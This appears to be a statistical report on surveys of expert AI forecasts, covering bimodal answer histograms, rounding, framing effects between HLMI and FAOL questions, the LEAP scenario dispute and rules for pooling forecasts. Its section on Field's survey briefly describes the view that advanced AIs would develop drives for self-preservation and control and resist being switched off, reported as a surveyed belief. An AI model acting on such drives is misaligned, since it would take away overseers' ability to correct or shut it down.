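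For any such panel, let $b$ be the standard deviation between experts and $w$ the standard deviation within each one. At the middle year, the density of experts who answer with probability $p$ is

$$f(p) = \frac{w}{b}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{z^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{w^2}{b^2}\right)\right],$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal cumulative curve reaches $p$. At 50% $z$ is zero, and $z^2$ grows toward 0% and 100%. The histogram is therefore U-shaped whenever between-expert spread exceeds within-expert spread. If the two are equal, every probability is equally common, and if experts are more unsure than divided, the answers gather around 50%.

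The same panel reproduces the sequence in Adamczewski's histograms. For a date 30 years before the middle year, 72% of the experts answer below 10% and 8% answer above 90%, so the histogram has a big cluster near zero and a long tail. For a date 30 years after the middle year, the percentages are reversed, even though no expert has changed their mind or joined a camp.

The raw ESPAI answers allow a rough check of whether this explains the difference between FAOL and HLMI. On a logarithmic scale, the 15th and 85th percentiles of the 50% dates give the spread between experts, and the medians of the 10% and 90% dates give a typical expert's own spread. If both distributions are roughly normal, the standard deviations for FAOL are 1.11 between experts and 0.36 for a typical expert, a ratio of about 3.1. For HLMI they are 0.95 and 0.90, a ratio of about 1.1. The rule therefore predicts a histogram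 with a pronounced U shape for FAOL and a nearly flat one for HLMI, which is close to what Adamczewski found.

These ratios are approximate, because the median answers for 10% and 90% probability may come from different people. Measuring the within-expert spread with the 15th or 85th percentile answers instead of the medians gives ratios of 1.8 to 2.3 for FAOL and 1.2 to 1.5 for HLMI, so the ratio is still higher for FAOL. As a separate check, among respondents who filled in probabilities, the 15th, 50th and 85th percentile answers for HLMI within 40 years were 10%, 50% and 95%. That is slightly wider than a flat distribution, which would give 15%, 50% and 85%.

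The two clusters for FAOL also depend on how confident the respondents were. If they had been as unsure as the HLMI respondents, the ratio would have been about 1.2 and the U shallow, even with the same disagreement over the central date. "Extremely polarised" is therefore too strong a description of the FAOL forecasts. The respondents could still fall into camps, but the evidence would have to be two peaks in their 50% dates, and the published percentiles are too coarse to show whether those exist.

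### Round numbers

Rounding can create peaks too. In one class that Schilling and colleagues examined, far too many men reported being exactly six feet tall, probably because men an inch or two shorter had rounded up. People who estimate probabilities favor 0%, 50% and 100%, and some choose 50% when they mean they have no idea.

In a hypothetical panel, the probabilities that experts actually believe are most common near 0% and become steadily rarer toward 100%, which no one believes. If everyone rounds to the nearest of 0%, 50% and 100%, then 44% of the panel answer 0%, half answer 50% and 6% answer 100%. The histogram of answers has two tall spikes, at 0% and 50%, even though the unrounded probabilities have only one peak.

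Adamczewski notes that many ESPAI respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. More than a quarter of those who gave a probability that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073 answered 100%. At least half of those who gave a probability of FAOL within ten years answered 0%. Some of them may have considered it impossible, but others probably meant 1% or 2%.

The dip test can reject a single peak when rounding is the only cause of the second one. A single-peaked distribution can have a spike only at its peak, so a second spike produces a dip of at least half its height. If 15% of a panel answers exactly 0% and another 15% exactly 50%, the dip is at least 0.075. In a sample of 250, a dip that large is overwhelming evidence against a single peak. Di Martino and colleagues warn more generally that in very large samples, trivial irregularities are enough to produce a significant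 result. An analyst should at least check whether the two peaks remain after grouping the answers into wide bins, and whether both sit on round numbers.

### Two views of AI risk

If the same people were consistently on the same side of several questions, that would be better evidence of camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship.

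Field concludes that AI experts cluster into two worldviews. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we will always be able to turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field identified the two views from correlations in the answers, as respondents who agreed with one statement in a set tended to agree with the others.

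These correlations show that the beliefs cluster, but they don't show that the experts fall into separate groups. The statements would still be correlated if experts were spread along a single scale from unworried to very worried, with most of them near the middle. Field's totals suggest a sizable middle. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, although the first belongs to the "agent" view and the second to the "tool" view.

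To find camps of people, an analyst would have to group the respondents by their full sets of answers. In the simulations in *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2022), 20 to 30 people per group were enough, but only if the groups were about four standard deviations apart, or about three with methods that let a person belong partly to each group. Adding more people beyond that didn't help. Field's sample is therefore large enough to find very distinct camps, if they exist.

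Safety researchers stand out most in Field's data. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the published percentages imply that only about eight respondents were safety researchers. Eight people that far from everyone else would add about 0.15 to the correlation between this statement and the claim that we can always turn AIs off. Field's chart of the two worldviews includes any statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25, so a few safety researchers may account for a good part of the pattern.

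### Does unfamiliarity make experts less concerned?

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. One of the concepts in the survey was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 63% of respondents had at most heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew at least "a fair amount" about it.) The more familiar respondents were with the concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

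That correlation is weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variance in answers. It could also arise without anyone having changed their mind. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read safety research, and some of them make it their career. Field recruited several such people through a safety fellowship. If the eight safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and the scale had a standard deviation of 1.3, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19. Recalculating the correlation for academics only would show how much of it remains.

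Nonresponse may also exaggerate the link between familiarity with the safety arguments and concern. Field acknowledges that skeptics may have been less inclined to take part. Skeptics who know the arguments well and think they are foolish could be especially hard to recruit, and their absence would make the link look stronger than it is.

Another problem is that Field measured knowledge of terms, and someone can understand why an AI might resist being turned off without knowing the name for it. Most respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence," but 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

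Field's survey included an experiment on whether reading about AI risk changes people's minds. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but too little to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference between the texts. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity. The result gives Field's explanation little support but doesn't refute it.

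AI Impacts' much larger survey gives a reason to doubt that low concern comes mainly from unfamiliarity. If it did, respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines should have given a lower median chance of extinction than respondents overall, but the two medians were the same.

### A split among foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed 362 people with an interest in AI and foreign policy between April and June 2026. Most respondents were based in North America, and only 17% of those who named a profession worked in AI or computer science research. Two questions used sliders from 0 to 100, one for how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035 and the other for how coherent international AI governance would be.

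*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, by Brandt and Segal, reports two peaks in the answers about frontier AI. Some 46% of respondents expected the capability to stay concentrated, and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% placed the slider between 40 and 60, where an even spread would have put 20%. The answers about governance had one peak, with more than 80% expecting low coherence, so the two peaks for frontier AI are unlikely to have come merely from a habit of dragging sliders toward the ends.

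Brandt and Segal don't report a formal test, but the published shares permit an estimate. If the answers on each side of the middle were spread evenly, the dip would be about 0.04. In a sample of this size, chance would produce a dip that large well under 1% of the time.

These two peaks are better evidence of camps than the FAOL histograms, because respondents estimated an outcome instead of giving the probability of an event by a fixed date. But the peaks could still exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose two experts both think that frontier AI will either stay with a few actors or spread to dozens, and that anything in between is unlikely. One gives concentration a 55% chance and the other gives it 45%. If each chooses the more likely outcome, they will set their sliders at opposite ends of the scale, although their opinions are almost the same. Brandt and Segal report that respondents showed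 "a high degree of epistemic humility" about their estimates, which fits this explanation.

The slider's wording may also have contributed. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, labels one end as two or three actors and the other as dozens, with nothing marked in between. Someone who expects ten actors could reasonably put the slider almost anywhere. Brandt and Segal themselves suggest that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently.

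In a shorter article on the results, CFR attributes the split to "two incompatible views on how AI will develop." It says one group expects progress to keep depending on ever larger and more expensive models, which only a few actors can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier AI smaller and cheaper. This explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire had no question about it.

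Age is the only personal characteristic for which Brandt and Segal report a difference on this question. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% forecast concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those 65 and older. Age accounts for only about 7% of the variance in which side people chose, and each side drew more than 30% of every age group. A better check would use another question from the same survey, which offered several descriptions of the frontier in 2035, including a US–China duopoly and a world with five or more leading actors. If the camps are real, people at opposite ends of the slider should mostly have chosen different descriptions.

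## How the wording of a question changes the answers

ESPAI gives randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of a question, and the groups often answer differently. One possible reason is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by wording or format when the event is the same. (Some psychologists use the term only for the effect of describing the same facts as a gain or as a loss.) Another is that the versions describe different events, in which case both groups could be right. Respondents may also have had no opinion before the survey and made up an answer from hints in the question.

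A framing effect doesn't prove that people invented their answers, even though invented answers are easy to shift. Someone who really thinks high-level machine intelligence is 20 to 40 years away could give the early end of that range for one wording of the question and the late end for another.

Few rewordings leave the meaning exactly the same, so it can be hard to tell whether answers differ because of the framing or because the new question describes a different event. But if event A can't happen unless B happens too, then A can't be more likely than B. When respondents rate A as more likely, the difference in meaning can't be the reason.

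### Years or probabilities

The clearest framing effect in ESPAI comes from its two answer formats. In the *fixed-years* format, respondents estimate probabilities for given years, and in the *fixed-probabilities* format, they estimate years for given probabilities. Both formats use the same definition of HLMI, and each respondent uses only one format. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the forecast time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

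The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same effect without any curve fitting. The median answers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years when respondents filled in probabilities for fixed years, but within 20 years when they filled in years for fixed probabilities. About 85% of those who filled in years thought that AI was at least as likely as not to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, compared with about half of those who filled in probabilities.

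Grace and colleagues don't explain the effect. One plausible cause is that asking for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely assumes there is such a year. A skeptic can write 0% next to 2043, but has no natural way to write "never" in a box for years. Adding a "never" option for half of the fixed-probabilities group would show how much this matters.

The published date of 2047, which was 24 years away, blends the two formats. One format alone would have given about 2040, and the other about 2057. Rounds can still be compared as long as the mix of formats stays the same. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Grace and colleagues also compared only the people in each round who had filled in years, and found a shift toward earlier dates that was much too large to be chance.

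The same care applies to the 2024 round, in which AI Impacts found advanced AI coming "sooner than we thought." Dropping the fixed-years format would have moved the 2023 date seven years earlier without anyone changing their mind, so the fairest comparison between rounds uses the same format for both.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116 is much larger and harder to classify. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions." If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. FAOL is also defined as requiring only that the machines "could be built," which if anything should make it earlier still. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the one for HLMI.

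Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point out differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI questions included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," so people who expect a war or a collapse might give later dates for FAOL.

Judging by the published curves, this probably doesn't explain much of the gap. In Adamczewski's reproduction, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, while FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. Suppose the two are the same event and a disruption would prevent it. Respondents would have to put the probability of a disruption by 2051 at more than 60% to lower the chance of the event by then from just over 50% to 20%. They would have to put the probability of a disruption by 2110 at less than 40% to lower the chance from 80% to only 50%. But the probability that a disruption has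 happened can't fall over time, and few researchers would put it above 60% by 2051 anyway.

The lead-in questions are a more promising explanation. Before the question about FAOL, respondents predicted when machines would be able to do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and predict when that would happen. After that exercise, it is hard to give FAOL an early date. HLMI's "every task" logically includes the hardest tasks too, but the question doesn't prompt respondents to think of one, so they may have pictured AI that is about as good as people in general.

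Another result from the survey fits this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the progress toward human-level performance in their own area had happened since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. People seem to give dates a few decades away when they think about a familiar area or about AI in general, and dates several decades later when they think about the last job to be automated.

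Respondents may also have understood the events differently. An earlier version of the paper suggested that people might associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or might think that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the second mistake. If many respondents did too, part of the gap reflects a real difference between two events, though one isn't the event the survey defined.

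AI Impacts could separate these explanations by giving half of the HLMI respondents the same questions about particular jobs first, and asking half of the FAOL respondents about FAOL straight away. If the gap mostly closed, the lead-in questions would be responsible.

Until someone runs that test, quoting only HLMI means choosing the wording that gives the earlier date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes its own headline figure as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers. Adamczewski finds that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely, and proposes a single curve that combines both questions. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Part of the difference from the official curves comes from taking medians instead of averages. Combining the questions makes sense if they are two imperfect measurements of the same event. If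 respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either, and it would be better to publish both dates.

### Four questions about extinction

In 2023, every ESPAI respondent answered the question about five long-run outcomes of HLMI and also one of three direct questions about extinction. The table uses the figures from Grace and colleagues.

| Event | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
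|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The answers are lower with the 100-year limit, as they should be, because the limit narrows the event. In the discussion under *AI Impacts Survey*, one reader attributed part of the variation to this limit, but thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. The difference of six percentage points is small enough to fit that view.

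Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet slightly more people gave the first a probability of at least 10%. This may be chance, which would produce a gap of four points or more about 9% of the time with samples of this size. If the gap is real, it is a framing effect, probably because naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

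The best evidence of a framing effect comes from comparing the first and last rows. "Extremely bad" outcomes presumably include more than extinction, and the question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, so the answers should be higher. But the mean was only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first direct question. Someone who has to make five numbers add up to 100 must take probability away from good or neutral outcomes to give more to extinction, which a direct question doesn't require. The reader in the *AI Impacts Survey* discussion pointed out that the answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. A few probably do, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

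Some changes of wording had no effect. When the survey asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, half the respondents saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference to the answers, so Grace and colleagues merged the two groups.

Comparisons between surveys are much less informative than these randomized ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first direct question for an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. That is around ten times the researchers' median, but most of the gap probably isn't due to wording. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The organizers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked it more than two years later.

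### Percentages or odds

All four extinction questions ask for a probability, so their similar medians don't show how researchers would answer in a different form. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (Bouchard, 2025) describes a test the institute ran with members of the public. People who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others answered in the form "1 in X" and were given the probabilities of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, as examples. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

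The event was the same, so this is a very large framing effect. But two things changed at once. The "1 in X" form makes tiny probabilities easy to write, while people who think in percentages tend not to go below 1%. The examples also gave respondents an idea of what kind of number to expect. Testing the odds format without examples would show which change had the larger effect. A LEAP author replied to Bouchard that the result reflects the special difficulty of measuring very low probabilities rather than the ordinary effects of phrasing. That is a fair reason not to expect such a large effect on forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, but the difficulty still applies to extinction, where many respondents might believe the probability is very low.

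The public's 5% is also the median answer to three of the four ESPAI questions. The public was estimating a different event, extinction from any cause, and AI researchers know far more about AI. Still, 5% may be a number that people choose when they want to say "unlikely, but worth worrying about." The agreement among ESPAI's versions is good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but weak evidence that they think the probability is 5% rather than 0.5%.

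### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as "best matching" the actual progress. One complaint was that the Forecasting Research Institute had confused these vote shares with probabilities, and there were others. In November 2025, Bouchard raised several objections, the first of which was to the scenarios themselves.

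In the slow scenario, AI can do half of day-long freelance software jobs and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option to choose. Bouchard argued that calling so much progress "slow" could raise everyone's expectations, and that the survey should have included a scenario with little or no progress.

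A LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, so a person who expects stagnation can choose "slow." More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. The author agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

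The reply shows that skeptics had a valid answer available, but not that the labels had no influence. Bouchard is right that nobody can measure such an influence from a single version of a question. Bouchard gave the slow scenario's capabilities less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. That now looks much too pessimistic about software, given what the Mythos preview could already do by spring 2026. The household robots support Bouchard's case better, since forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable one until 2032.

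Reporting shares as probabilities was the more serious problem. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal distinguishes the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will choose "rapid". The institute asked for the share, but described the answers in a footnote as the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice, and reported them in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

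These numbers can be very different for the same person. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice if progress really were rapid, and a 20% chance if it weren't. The overall chance that "rapid" is the most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

The share works in a similar way. Let $p$ be the expert's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and $b$ the share that would choose it otherwise. The expected share is

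$$s = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 20%, that answer implies about a 4% chance of rapid progress. If $a$ is 60% and $b$ is 5%, it implies a 33% chance. The survey didn't collect $a$ or $b$, so nobody can convert the published 23% into a probability.

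Respondents probably didn't do this algebra. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster said afterward that he had answered as if it asked for the probability of rapid progress. The 23% average therefore likely mixes answers to different questions, and rewriting the report can't fix that.

The institute asked about the panel partly so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario has come true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's authors, also argued that it is useful to separate a stubborn expert's own view from that expert's prediction of what colleagues will say. (Predictions of other people's answers can also help to find knowledge that only a minority has.) titotal accepted the argument about scoring but replied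 that a single question can't separate an expert's own view from a prediction about colleagues. Someone who predicts a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think the panel's choice will be random.

Karger also objected that the report had five main findings, each supported by several kinds of evidence, and that the error didn't affect them much. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report. But only a handful of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and readers were especially likely to quote this one.

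By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The corrected statement is accurate but much less useful to anyone who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

Karger and colleagues' economic study asked directly for the probabilities of similar scenarios, so it gives some idea of how people might have answered a better question. Its economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%. Guesses about the vote for "rapid" may well be higher, because a few panelists would probably choose it even in a slow or moderate world. But the two groups were made up of different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

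titotal recommends asking for the probability of each scenario, and then asking separately about the panel's most common choice or its likely split, so that at least one answer can be scored. The 2026 question from the Forecasting Research Institute about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists is already clearer. Respondents still have to predict their colleagues' judgment, but they know that the answer should be a probability.

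### Does sensitivity to wording mean that experts know nothing?

Disagreement among experts who answer the same question in the same format is mostly larger than the effect of changing the wording. When respondents gave the number of years until an even chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, a sevenfold range, while changing the format doubles the typical answer. Asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) multiplies the median by 3.5, from 20 years to 70, but the middle 70% of FAOL answers cover a tenfold range.

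If dates are measured on a logarithmic scale, and the groups are equal in size with roughly normal distributions, the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities would account for about 12% of the variance in respondents' 50% dates for HLMI. A randomly chosen fixed-years respondent would give a later date than a randomly chosen fixed-probabilities respondent about 70% of the time. The choice between tasks and occupations would account for about 27% of the variance in the combined answers, and a randomly chosen FAOL respondent would give a later date than a randomly chosen HLMI respondent about 80% of the time. The comparable probability for experts and the public across LEAP's questions was only 58%, so the wording of a question can matter more than which of those groups answers it.

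Answers to the three direct questions about extinction differ much less from one wording to another than from one respondent to another. In the two questions that differ most, 51% and 41% of respondents answered at least 10%, and even there wording explains only about 1% of the variance in who did so. Wording made a large difference, however, in the public's odds test.

A framing effect proves that there is some error in people's answers, but not that they know nothing about the subject, as some critics would argue. Estimates of 17 and 34 years are 17 years apart, so whatever year HLMI arrives, they must be wrong by at least 8.5 years on average. The error could be larger, but a forecast that was off by 8.5 years would still be quite useful for planning.

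Respondents' answers depend heavily on what the question is about. Among people who filled in probabilities for 50 years ahead, the median chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job was 90%, while the median chance of FAOL was 10%. These medians would be similar if respondents were inventing numbers from the format alone. Respondents were also right to rate FAOL as less likely, because it includes the retail job. However, the reversed order of HLMI and FAOL shows that they don't always work out how one event relates to another.

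However, some of the spread between experts may not reflect considered disagreement. People who make up their answers will also differ from one another, and a survey that asks each person once can't separate made-up answers from considered ones. Repeating the question can help. In spring 2026, 74% of LEAP participants gave a forecast of AI's impact on society within one point of their forecast in the first survey. That is mildly reassuring, but most people choose neighboring levels on the scale, so even unrelated answers would often be within a point of each other.

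The evidence supports the narrower criticism that the exact numbers deserve less trust than comparisons made with the same wording. The move toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 holds up within a single format, and the gap in HLMI dates between respondents who studied in Asia and in North America appears in all three rounds. The wording can't explain either pattern, though this doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. For extinction, even the rough size of the number is in doubt. Giving a random half of AI researchers the "1 in X" format would be an easy way to find out how much of the 5% comes from asking for a percentage.

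## Combining forecasts, and when not to combine them

*Pooling* means combining several forecasts into one by a stated rule. ESPAI's 2047 date and every LEAP median are pooled forecasts. People who commission surveys usually want a number like this, and there is a good argument for giving them one. Experts hold partly independent information, so their errors partly cancel and the pooled forecast should be more accurate than most of the individual ones, though each step of this argument can fail.

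### The case for one number

In a review of ways to combine probability distributions, Clemen and Winkler (1999) say that people consult several experts to obtain as much information as possible. One AI researcher may know a lot about chips and another about robotics, and a combined forecast can draw on what both know.

How far the errors cancel depends on how much the experts have in common. Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If the errors average zero in the long run, the typical error of the mean of $n$ forecasts is

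$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If experts' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 12 forecasts cuts the typical error to 29% of a single expert's, and averaging 100 cuts it to 10%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 12 forecasts cuts the typical error to 60% and averaging 100 cuts it only to 55%, which is close to the minimum. Even an unlimited number of these forecasts would reduce the error only about as much as three or four independent ones.

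This fits a rule of thumb in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, where practitioners recommended at least six experts and felt that the benefit of adding more begins to drop off after 12. They did not measure this, but it is what the formula predicts for people who share a moderate amount of evidence. A survey of 2,778 researchers who read the same papers may contain far less information than 2,778 independent forecasts would.

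The classic evidence that a combined estimate beats most of the individual ones comes from a competition to guess the weight of an ox, which the statistician Francis Galton analyzed in 1907. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Judging by the percentiles Galton published, about nine in ten entrants were further off than the median. But all the entrants saw the same animal, and some guessed too high while others guessed too low.

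Only a weaker claim holds in every case. If $x_i$ are the forecasts, $\bar{x}$ is their mean and $\theta$ is the truth, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of a panel's mean forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. The mean's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' average, and the gap is widest when the members disagree most. The mean can still be less accurate than many of the members. Panel B, from the start of this report, gave answers of 2029, 2031, 2047, 2063 and 2065, with a mean of 2047. If human-level AI arrives in 2046, the mean is closer than four of the five experts and ties with the other. If it arrives in 2030, the mean is off by 17 years, while two of the experts are off by only one.

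When experts use rival models, averaging their forecasts may not cancel their errors. If one model is right, the truth is probably near one camp's answer, and the mean lies between the camps. Experts who share sources are all likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### The main rules

Suppose $n$ experts give an event probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The simplest rule is the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$, and the next simplest is the median. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest.

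The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability into odds, $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$. It then multiplies the odds together, takes the $n$th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$o = \left(\prod_i o_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

Adamczewski compares the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean of odds using two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10%, then 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic means are 5.5% and 5.05%, so the result barely changes when one expert's probability is ten times lower. For the geometric mean, the first pair becomes odds of 1/99 and 1/9. Their product is 1/891, whose square root is about 0.034, or a probability of 3.2%. The second pair has odds of 1/999 and 1/9, and the same steps give 1.0%.

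*Extremizing* pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than 1. The table shows each rule's result for an invented panel of five, before and after one of the extreme answers becomes more extreme.

| Rule | 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | Lowest answer changed to 0.001% | Highest answer changed to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.0% | 19.0% | 26.8% |
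| Median | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| The same, extremized with $a = 1.5$ | 2.0% | 0.5% | 6.6% |

For an unlikely event, the mean depends mostly on the people who think it is likely. The person who answered 60% keeps this panel's mean above 12% whatever the other four say. The median depends on how many answers lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are, and trimming discards the outermost answers as probable mistakes. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to answers near 0% or 100%, which makes sense if someone who says 0.001% has good reason to. Adamczewski finds this appealing in theory but warns that extreme forecasts may just be overconfident.

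The argument for extremizing is that each expert has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each sees independent evidence that triples the odds of the event. Both will say 75%. Someone who saw all the evidence would put the odds at 9 to 1, or 90%, which is what extremizing with $a = 2$ gives. If both had seen the same evidence, 75% would be right. The correct value of $a$ therefore depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which is hard to measure.

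Extremizing can also push in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose the two people start at 1%, and separate evidence raises each of them to 10%. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so combining it would justify a forecast of about 55%. But the usual formula with $a = 2$ turns 10% into 1.2%, because it moves forecasts away from 50% rather than from the 1% where they started. Extremizing has improved averages in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, but that is weak support for using it on the chance of human extinction, where there is no agreed starting point.

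Analysts can also give some experts more weight than others. A guide to scientific uncertainty from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) describes how some researchers test experts on related questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, though other decision scientists doubt that this is wise. The guide reports that simple weighted combinations usually perform as well as more sophisticated methods, and that the choice of method makes little difference when the experts' distributions overlap a lot.

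### What the choice of rule does to ESPAI

When each expert supplies a whole curve of probabilities by year, analysts can pool the curves vertically, by combining the probabilities for each year, or horizontally, by combining the years for each probability. Averaging the years fails on ESPAI because a few enormous answers dominate the average. The median gives the same curve either way, because the experts who put the chance by 2073 at 50% or more are the same experts whose curves reach 50% by 2073.

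The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so one such answer makes the whole product zero, whatever the other respondents said. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried *winsorizing*, which replaces answers beyond some limit with the limit itself, such as counting everything under 1% as 1%, but the choice of limits then largely determines the result. The result matched the ordinary mean only when the limits were about 10% and 90%. Adamczewski considers those limits extreme, since the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% years.

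That left the mean, which the official analysis uses, and the median, which Adamczewski chose for his curve combining HLMI and FAOL. He resampled the FAOL answers so that the two questions count equally. The table compares this curve with his reproduction of the official 2023 curves.

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
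| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined curve reaches 80% before either of the official curves. Merging two questions can't cause that by itself, so the change from mean to median must be responsible. The median reaches 80% as soon as half the answers do, but the mean can't reach it while a large minority still gives very low probabilities. For FAOL, some respondents' low answers keep the mean below 80% for centuries.

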